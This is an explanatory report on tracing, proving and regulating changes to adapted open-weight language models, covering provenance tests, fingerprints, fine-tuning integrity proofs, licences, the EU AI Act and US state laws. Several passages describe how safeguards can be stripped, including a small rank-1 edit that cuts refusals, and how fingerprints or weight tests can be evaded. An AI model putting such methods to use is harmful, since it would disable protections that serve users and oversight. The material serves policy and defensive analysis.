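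Leading developers do not seem to rely on built-in locks yet. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight language models of 2025, from companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. None of the reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing before release what hostile fine-tuning could do. Companies may do such work without reporting it, but Casper and colleagues note that private developers currently have little incentive to do it.

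## Tracing and proving what was changed in an adapted model

An owner that cannot reliably lock a released model may still want to know whether someone else's model descends from it, what that person changed, and whether the change stayed within limits the two sides had agreed. An owner that hosts every variant can check its own files. For copies on other people's machines, what the owner can learn depends on whether it can read the other model's weights, can only send it questions, or has the modifier's cooperation.

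### What public model pages record

The easiest evidence to collect is what developers write about their own models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and drew family trees from the parent models that developers declared. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, and some families ran to nearly 40 generations.

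About a third of the models had no model card, the document that describes a model's uses, performance and risks. Models with declared relatives almost always had one, but a child model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivative models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated".

Parent and child models also had different licences in 14.98% of the 320,065 links between them, or about 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive licences to more open ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence prohibits certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Where a child's licence differed, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Whatever the legal effect of the new label, a user who reads only the child's page will not learn of the parent's restrictions.

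*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models named a base model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Many of the others may have no base model, but their pages don't show which ones. In a smaller set of 6,664 models, 93.4% had no licence file. Developers choose whether to declare a base model, and one who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field blank, so an owner needs evidence from the model itself.

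### Comparing weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on an accident of training. Each layer of a model contains thousands of neurons, and their order makes no difference to what the layer computes, as long as their connections move with them. Two models that start from separate random weights will therefore have similar neurons in unrelated positions. Fine-tuning adjusts the neurons but leaves them where they are. The test has four steps:

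1. In each layer, pair every neuron of one model with a similar neuron of the other, using each neuron once.
2. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order, with neuron 1 matched to neuron 1, neuron 2 to neuron 2, and so on.
3. Calculate how often unrelated models would agree at least this closely by chance. This probability is the p-value.
4. Combine the p-values from all the layers.

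With only ten neurons, unrelated models would match in perfect order about once in 3.6 million comparisons. The owner can also calculate the false-alarm rate instead of estimating it from examples. An owner who treats a p-value below one in a million as proof of descent will wrongly accuse about one in a million unrelated models.

Zhu and colleagues ran their test on the 210 pairs formed by 21 models of the same design. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One descendant of Llama 2 had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2.

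Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the neurons after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a more robust version that pairs the neurons twice, using two different sets of signals within each layer. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the two pairings still agree in related models. The new version still worked after individual layers were retrained from scratch, but its false-alarm rate is based on experiments with 141 pairs of unrelated models and has no mathematical guarantee.

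An owner with access to both sets of weights can also subtract one from the other to find which layers changed and by how much, provided the two models have the same layout. The more robust test can locate the shared parts when the layouts differ. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. The owner still has to run the adapted model to learn what the changes do.

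If a competitor trains a new model from random weights on the answers of an owner's model, the test counts the two models as independent.

### Comparing answers

A company that runs a copied model behind an API doesn't have to show anyone its weights. The original model's owner can then examine only the copy's answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that answers vary more than weights do and are less reliable evidence. For example, when Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities, CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2, looked less like Llama 2 than some independently trained models did.

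*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for mistakes that a suspect model shares with the owner's model, as evidence that one was adapted from the other. The owner gives its own model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keeps 40 that the model confidently gets wrong, choosing the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options, and favouring questions on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The owner then gives the suspect model the 40 questions, with the options in four different orders, and counts the matching answers. In one illustration, a chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of the 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model did so on 10.

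In a test of 770 pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It detected 93.5% in another test, which varied system prompts, sampling settings and other deployment features. It needs only text from the suspect model, and the questions take 38 seconds to run.

Older methods did far worse in the same 770-pair test, where the best detected 19.4%. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduced one of these methods and reported that it found 80–90% of derived models in the paper's own benchmarks. Much of the gap is due to the format of the questions, because many comparisons gave the parent plain text and the descendant chat messages. When every model received plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

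A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for searching a public hub. Suppose an owner checks 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from its own. It would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 99 others, so more than half of its accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the sole basis for enforcement, and they did not test the method against people trying to evade it. Because the questions come from a public set, someone could retrain a copied model to answer them differently.

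### Fingerprints planted by the owner

An owner that plans ahead can plant a fingerprint, a hidden pattern to look for later in a suspect model's answers. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues made models leave a faint statistical mark only when they answer in a chosen domain, such as French (*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, 2025).

At each step, a secret key and the previous token select a quarter of the vocabulary as "green". The owner takes a frozen copy of its model and raises the green tokens' logits by 4. The owner then trains the model to imitate those altered probabilities on French text and to behave as before on everything else. This training puts the pattern in the weights, so a user cannot remove it by deleting a line of code, as they could with the noise that AIM adds.

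To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 1,000 questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers. An unmarked model uses about 25%. If $g$ is the green share and $n$ the number of tokens, the test score, leaving out a correction to the variance, is

$$z = \frac{g - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / n}}$$

Treating any score above about 3.1 as a detection gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose fine-tuning has nearly erased the mark and only 26% of the tokens are green. The score is 0.23 over 100 tokens, which is no evidence of the mark, but it rises to 7.3 over 100,000 tokens, which is overwhelming evidence. The owner can therefore make up for a weaker mark by asking the model more questions, and 1,000 questions cost about $0.20.

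Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They detected the mark after every kind of fine-tuning they tried, including training on French conversations, and after removing half the weights or translating the answers into Chinese and back. Average benchmark scores changed by no more than a point. Someone who learned that French was the marked domain could refuse all questions in French, but would lose French-speaking customers.

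An owner that licenses copies to several companies may also want to know which company leaked its copy. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) trained each copy to give sensible but unusual answers to a different set of secret questions. OML 1.0 relies on fingerprints of this kind. They fitted 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without much loss of ability. An owner needs many pairs because each may become useless once it appears in a public dispute. Licensees can also compare their copies and refuse any question on which the copies disagree. To counter this, the researchers gave each pair to a random selection of copies, so that colluding licensees would still have some pairs in common. With about 500 pairs in each copy, they could nearly always identify at least one of three colluders.

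Evidence is mixed on how well these pairs survive fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues found that 77% of 1,024 pairs still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. When Gloaguen and colleagues tried the method, it passed their detection test in only 1 of 18 combinations of model and fine-tuning. The test required about 400 exact matches out of 1,024, which a 77% survival rate would easily exceed. But they used longer answers and chat models, while the original experiment used one-token answers in a base model. The longer answers may explain much of the difference, since one changed word spoils an exact match.

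A fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning may still fail against a deliberate attack. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) designed attacks that completely evaded ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. A dishonest company could also plant a fingerprint in someone else's model and claim to own it, so an owner would probably need training records as well to prove its case.

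### Proving that a change stayed within limits

None of these methods helps much with the law firm's variant, which may be on a private server that the owner can neither inspect nor query. The firm has already told the owner where the model came from. The owner wants to know whether the firm kept to their agreement, but the firm does not want to hand over weights trained on its clients' documents.

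Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a way to satisfy both. The modifier proves that the new model differs from a trusted base only in a permitted way, without showing the new weights. It starts by publishing a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, like a sealed envelope. The two sides divide the model into blocks, such as individual weight matrices, and set a limit for each. If $W_0$ is a block of the base model and $W^*$ the same block afterwards, the limit applies to the difference $\Delta = W^* - W_0$. There are three classes of permitted change:

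| Class | Limit on $\Delta$ | Suits | Proof per block | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-bounded | Overall size below a set value | Gentle training of all the weights | 20–40 kilobytes | 14 milliseconds |
| Low-rank | Rank no higher than $r$ | LoRA adapters | 4–10 kilobytes at rank 8 | 5 milliseconds |
| Sparse | At most $k$ weights differ | Edits to a few parts of the model | 3–5 kilobytes for 100 weights | 9 milliseconds |

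The complete proof for a language model with 7 billion weights was 3.8 megabytes. It took 8.2 minutes to produce on one high-end chip and about 310 milliseconds to check. A general-purpose proof of the same facts would exceed a gigabyte. Shang and Chen also produced proofs for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, in 12 seconds and for a small six-layer classifier in 0.8 seconds. They describe producing proofs for models with 70 to 500 billion weights as an unsolved engineering challenge, so changes to a variant as large as Thomson cannot yet be proved this way.

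The norm-bounded check can reject an honest modifier who stays within the limit. It adds up all the changes with random plus and minus signs, many times over, and rejects the model if any total is too large. These totals depend on the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), but the limit applies to the spectral norm (the most the change can stretch any signal), which can be far smaller. The supporting argument assumes that the Frobenius norm is no larger than the spectral norm, when the reverse is true. The threshold is also loose. By the published formula, a change with a Frobenius norm 10% above the limit would almost always pass, although Shang and Chen report that their prototype rejects changes 10% over.

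The rank check is on firmer ground. It turns each matrix into a polynomial, using the entries as coefficients. Take a tiny change with rank 1:

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix} \quad\rightarrow\quad 1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)$$

A rank-1 change factors this way, into one polynomial in $X$ times one in $Y$, and a rank-$r$ change is a sum of $r$ such products. The modifier commits to the factors before anyone knows which values of $X$ and $Y$ the check will use. At $X = 2$ and $Y = 5$, both sides of the example equal 77. If the modifier had secretly changed the 6 to a 7, the left side would be 87 and the check would fail. No other single product equals the altered polynomial everywhere, and with enough possible values of $X$ and $Y$, a chance match is extremely unlikely.

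### The law firm's rank-16 adapter

Suppose the firm's base model has 32 layers, and its agreement with the owner allows a rank-16 adapter on two matrices in each layer and no other change. The firm could prove that it complied as follows:

1. The owner publishes a commitment to the base model.
2. The firm trains its adapter on past reviews. For each of the 64 adapted matrices, it learns the usual pair $B$ and $A$.
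3. The firm commits to the new model, and to 16 polynomials in $X$ and 16 in $Y$ for each adapted matrix.
4. A fixed formula computes the test values $x$ and $y$ from these commitments, so the firm can't choose convenient ones.
5. For each adapted matrix, the firm reveals what the polynomials equal at that point, and the owner checks that

$$P_{W^*}(x,y) - P_{W_0}(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{16} f_k(x)\,g_k(y)$$

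6. For all the other blocks, the firm proves that no weights changed.

Here $P$ is the polynomial for a whole matrix, and $f_k$ and $g_k$ are the factors. Shang and Chen tested adapters only at rank 8, but the proof's size grows roughly in proportion to the rank, so at rank 16 each adapted matrix might need a proof of 8 to 20 kilobytes, or about 0.5 to 1.3 megabytes for all 64. The owner would learn that the adapter has the agreed form, but nothing about how the firm's partners grade an indemnity.

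If the firm merged the adapter into the model's weights and rounded the results, the tiny rounding errors would usually give the difference between the original and adapted weights a rank far above 16, and the firm would fail the check even if it had been honest. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this.

The firm could also ask for such a proof. Shang and Chen's main example is a cloud service that promises to make only a small update but secretly makes a larger one. A firm that ordered its variant from a hosting company could check that the company had added only the adapter.

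### A small change can still remove a safeguard

The proof limits how the weights changed, but this is only loosely related to how the model behaves. In the earlier example of a weakened refusal, moving two logits by 2 in opposite directions cut the refusal rate from 95% to 27%. Someone could do this by editing only two rows of the last weight matrix, so that the logits shift when the model's internal signals indicate a harmful request. That edit has rank 1. In a model with 128,000 tokens, it changes less than 0.002% of the matrix, and if the internal signal is strong, each weight needs to move only slightly. The edit could therefore satisfy any of the three kinds of limit.

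The law firm's agreement would rule out this edit because it does not allow changes to the last matrix. But a rank-16 adapter in the earlier layers might have a similar effect, and the firm could cause it by accident while training on harmless contracts. Limiting the rank of a change also does not limit its size, so an owner would want to limit both.

Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs do not certify behaviour. They argue that the limits still make an attacker's work harder, because planting a hidden behaviour or removing safeguards usually takes larger or more widespread changes than ordinary fine-tuning. That may be true of many attacks, but their reported results cover only whether the checks detect changes that break the limits, not how much harm someone could do within them.

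The proof also does not show which model the firm runs, so the firm could prove that one variant complies and then load another. Cryptographic systems can prove that a given answer came from a given model, but they require substantial computation. An owner that wants to know whether the safeguards still work has to test the variant directly, which means asking the firm to let an outsider question a model trained on privileged documents.

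## Licences and law: who answers for an adapted model

A lock can restrict who runs or changes a model, but not what they use it for. A licence can also restrict use, because it is the owner's legal permission to use the model on stated terms, and those terms can refer to anything a court could establish. For example, the use policy for Meta's Llama 3.1 models forbids the unlicensed practice of law. The law firm could build its contract reviewer on Llama, but an unqualified business that used the same weights to sell legal advice would break the terms, even if the two models wrote identical text.

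Licences can also create duties that nobody could build into a model's weights. An owner could require the firm to report each round of fine-tuning, let an auditor test the variant, or pay any fine its changes cause.

A lock acts before any harm occurs, and it applies to people who ignore the law. A licence helps only after the owner has discovered a breach and found somebody worth suing. The law firm will probably comply with a licence because it has money and a reputation to lose and answers to a professional regulator. An anonymous person who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model has much less to lose.

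The law is also unsettled on whether copyright covers weights. Copyright normally protects human authorship, and a training program calculates the weights automatically. If copyright doesn't apply, a licence may work only as a contract, which might not bind someone who got a copy from a third party without accepting the terms.

### Three licences compared

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Meta and Google wrote their own licences for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. All three licences allow commercial use and fine-tuning, under different conditions.

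| Term | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | None in the licence; a short separate policy requires users to obey the law | A list of prohibited uses | A list of prohibited uses |
| Limits on size | None | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release need Meta's permission | None |
| Passing on a modified version | Include the licence and mark changed files | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama" | Include the agreement, mark changed files and bind recipients to the limits on use |
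| Ending the permission | The copyright licence is irrevocable | Meta can end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Google can end it after a breach, and the user must then delete the model |

A firm that adapted a model to review contracts and used it only in-house would hardly notice the differences between the licences. If it sold the model to other firms, the Llama terms would affect its branding, and the Gemma terms would require it to include Google's restrictions in its own contracts. If it had adapted an OpenAI model released under Apache 2.0, it could sell its version on almost any terms, and OpenAI could not withdraw its permission.

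The Gemma terms also count a model as a derivative if someone trains it on Gemma's answers to make it perform similarly. Comparing the two models' weights would not detect this kind of copying, so Google would need other evidence of it.

Conditions like these can disqualify an owner from an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which excuses providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission lists terms that disqualify a licence, including bans on commercial use and extra licensing requirements above a certain number of users. Llama's 700-million-user clause appears to be such a requirement. Owners can keep the exemption while forbidding uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate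 and don't unfairly single out particular users.

### Enforcement so far

Owners have rarely enforced their terms in public. In March 2023 Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, which removed a tool for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model. Meta had offered that model only to approved researchers. The notice concerned unauthorised copying, though, and the weights kept circulating. No court appears to have ruled against a downstream user for breaking the use restrictions or naming rules of an open-weight model.

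Many derivative models on Hugging Face have licences that differ from their parents', which suggests that not everyone complies with the original terms. An owner that sued over a breach would have to prove where the model came from, and might lose the argument about copyright. Most of the people it could sue have little money, and suing them could discourage the adoption that the owner wanted when it released the weights.

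Unenforced licence terms can still influence careful organisations. A law firm would read them before building a product on the model, and a buyer of that product might ask to see them. But powerful customers may refuse an owner's limits, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's.

### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the model's owner. A recital to the Act recognises that fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever did the fine-tuning becomes the provider. The Commission did so in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

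Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than one third as much training compute as the original model did. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. A common estimate for a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

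where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. Suppose an owner trained a model on 30 trillion tokens and a user trains all of it on another 200 billion. The number of weights cancels out, so the user's share is

$$\frac{200\text{ billion}}{30\text{ trillion}} \approx 0.7\%$$

The user would need more than 10 trillion tokens to pass one third.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. The $10^{23}$ figure comes from the guidelines, which use it as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

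Using the substitute threshold can change whether a user counts as a provider. If the model in the example has 40 billion weights, its original training took about $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The extra training took $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, which is 0.7% of the original total but exceeds the substitute threshold. An owner that discloses how many tokens it used therefore keeps some of its users from becoming providers. The law firm would stay below the threshold either way, because training this model on its 90 million tokens of past reviews would take about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly 1/1,500 of even the lower substitute threshold.

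An earlier draft was much stricter. It set a fixed limit of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, whatever the size of the original model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The 200-billion-token run would have used 16 times that many.

The final test appears not to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the main changes, which include later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on "nudifier" apps, but no change to the rule on modifiers. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, apparently by mistake, since the Commission's own document is dated July 18, 2025. It is less clear how the Commission would count several small modifications that together pass one third. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (Orrick, 2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total.

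A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and published summary of training content need to cover only the data it added. Its duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

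Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model recalled from the market. The CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, which supervises these models, expects to use its formal powers when technical discussions with companies are not enough.

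### Size and danger

Compute measures how large a change is, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. Removing a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Small changes can also make a model much more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques applied after the main training, such as fine-tuning and teaching a model to use tools. Most of these techniques improved benchmark scores more than using five times as much training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

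A relative limit also allows the most computation to people who modify the largest models. If the original took $10^{26}$ operations, a modifier could use $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ without passing one third of that amount. That is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model has systemic risk.

The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but uses it because it reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. It prefers a relative limit because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would be stricter for users of large models. It also argues that an owner can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the limit will change systemic risk. That is a good reason to make those who make large modifications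 responsible, but it doesn't show that owners can foresee the effects of small ones.

In principle the guidelines can cover a small but dangerous change, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indication and the underlying question is whether the change is significant. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they pass that threshold. A company reading the FAQ would reasonably conclude that removing a safeguard with a few hundred training steps leaves it outside the rules. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), who work in legal compliance, also point out in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that modifiers may struggle to measure compute without the owner's help.

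Regulators could compare the models' behaviour instead. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider comparing the original and modified models' abilities or their answers to individual questions, as well as using proxies such as compute and data. Comparing behaviour is closer to what matters, but someone has to choose the questions and test every variant. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a structured check for new or increased risks.

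A combined test seems better than either part alone. The compute threshold spares thousands of harmless modifiers from paperwork, but it is nearly useless for finding the harmful ones. Even a better threshold for training would not cover everything. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that developers can also raise a model's performance by using more compute when it answers, and finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares attaches an obligation to doing so.

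### Who answers below the threshold

Almost every modifier falls below the one-third threshold, and the Act does not specify who must then keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. An exception may apply if the modifier markets the result under its own name. The Act gives the owner no right to demand information from the modifier, so Orrick advises including that right in the licence, along with audit rights, limits on fine-tuning and compensation for fines. An owner can negotiate such terms with a commercial customer. Imposing them on everyone who downloads an open-weight model would be much harder, and the owner could lose its open-source exemption by doing so.

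With hosted fine-tuning, it is not obvious who counts as the modifier. The Commission decides case by case and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If the law firm supplies the examples but the owner trains, stores and runs the variant, the owner could well be the modifier.

Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, products built for sensitive purposes such as hiring. A company that substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use, becomes its provider regardless of how much compute it used. If the law firm adapted its contract reviewer to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system even without further training. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), retraining a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider did not plan for it in its first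 assessment. Most of the duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2, 2027 at the earliest.

Compliance with the AI Act doesn't settle who pays for harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model should count as a manufacturer under the Directive and be liable for defects. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so if the law firm's variant missed an uncapped indemnity, the client would probably need to rely on its contract with the firm or on negligence law.

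Hacker and Holweg also suggest a practical way to allocate blame by keeping a copy of the base model and testing it on the request that went wrong. If only the variant makes the mistake, the fault probably lies in the adaptation. This is harder once the owner has retired the base model, so a firm with a hosted variant should want the owner to keep a copy after it stops selling access. The test is also less conclusive when fine-tuning has weakened an already fragile safeguard, since both the owner and the firm that adapted the model then contributed to the failure.

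### Three US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a frontier model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer, because the statute reserves that term for someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. One stage of Thomson's training used 200 billion tokens on a model with 397 billion weights, which comes to at most about $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 1/200 of the threshold.

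The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Some law firms earn more than that, but the compute test excludes them. Owners must account for their own changes, because a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, also place their main duties on large frontier developers. New York will require them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. These laws do not target organisations that fine-tune someone else's model on their own documents. California's definitions also do not cover someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from a downloaded frontier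 model, though other laws may apply to what that person does with it.

### Options for closing the gap

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Williams and colleagues compared several ways to regulate people who modify models. A government could regulate them directly, for example by requiring them to register, update the model's documentation, test the variant, restore damaged safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the model's owner, and well-meaning modifiers would know what the law requires.

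Modifiers are hard to regulate because they are numerous and varied. The costs of compliance would burden small companies most, and some would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect to be caught. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to recognise a risk they have created. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) warn in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that as groups learn to share the cost of training, the developers of a capable model may be scattered and even anonymous, which makes it hard to charge them for safety testing or hold them to its results.

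Regulating owners involves far fewer companies, and most of them have more money and expertise. A law could require them to test how modifications might raise risk, check who their customers are, monitor fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin for changes that users are likely to make. Williams and colleagues give the example of a rule that would make owners block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute, or run extra checks before allowing it. Many owners already do some of these things.

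Most of these measures depend on the owner hosting the model. They also give the owner a reason to ban useful modifications and to keep more customer data, which a law firm with confidential documents would resist. A company might avoid restrictions on its own training by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model. And if the owner's precautions failed, the regulator might have no power over whoever modified the model.

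A government could instead rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue those who carelessly harm them. Neither requires a new regulator, and guidance can serve as a trial for later rules. Courts can deal with risks that no legislator anticipated, and they award damages only where harm has occurred. But an injured person may be unable to prove which change to a model caused the harm, or that the developer was careless. Case law also develops slowly, and small developers may never read the guidance. Liability does little to deter someone who is anonymous or has no money.

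Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for both owners and modifiers, and including modification risks in any regulation of owners. They say governments should meanwhile watch for harm from modified models, and regulate modifiers directly if the other measures are not enough. The rule they sketch would apply only to modifiers of models that the law already covers, and only if they knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or had other reasons to believe they might have created an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that they had reduced it.

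This would target dangerous changes much better than the one-third test does, because removing a safeguard on purpose would count no matter how little compute it took. But it would be harder to apply to accidents. A law firm that weakened its model's refusals by training on contracts would not be covered unless it knew about the damage or had reason to suspect it. The firm could stay outside the rule by never checking for damage, unless the rule also required some testing.
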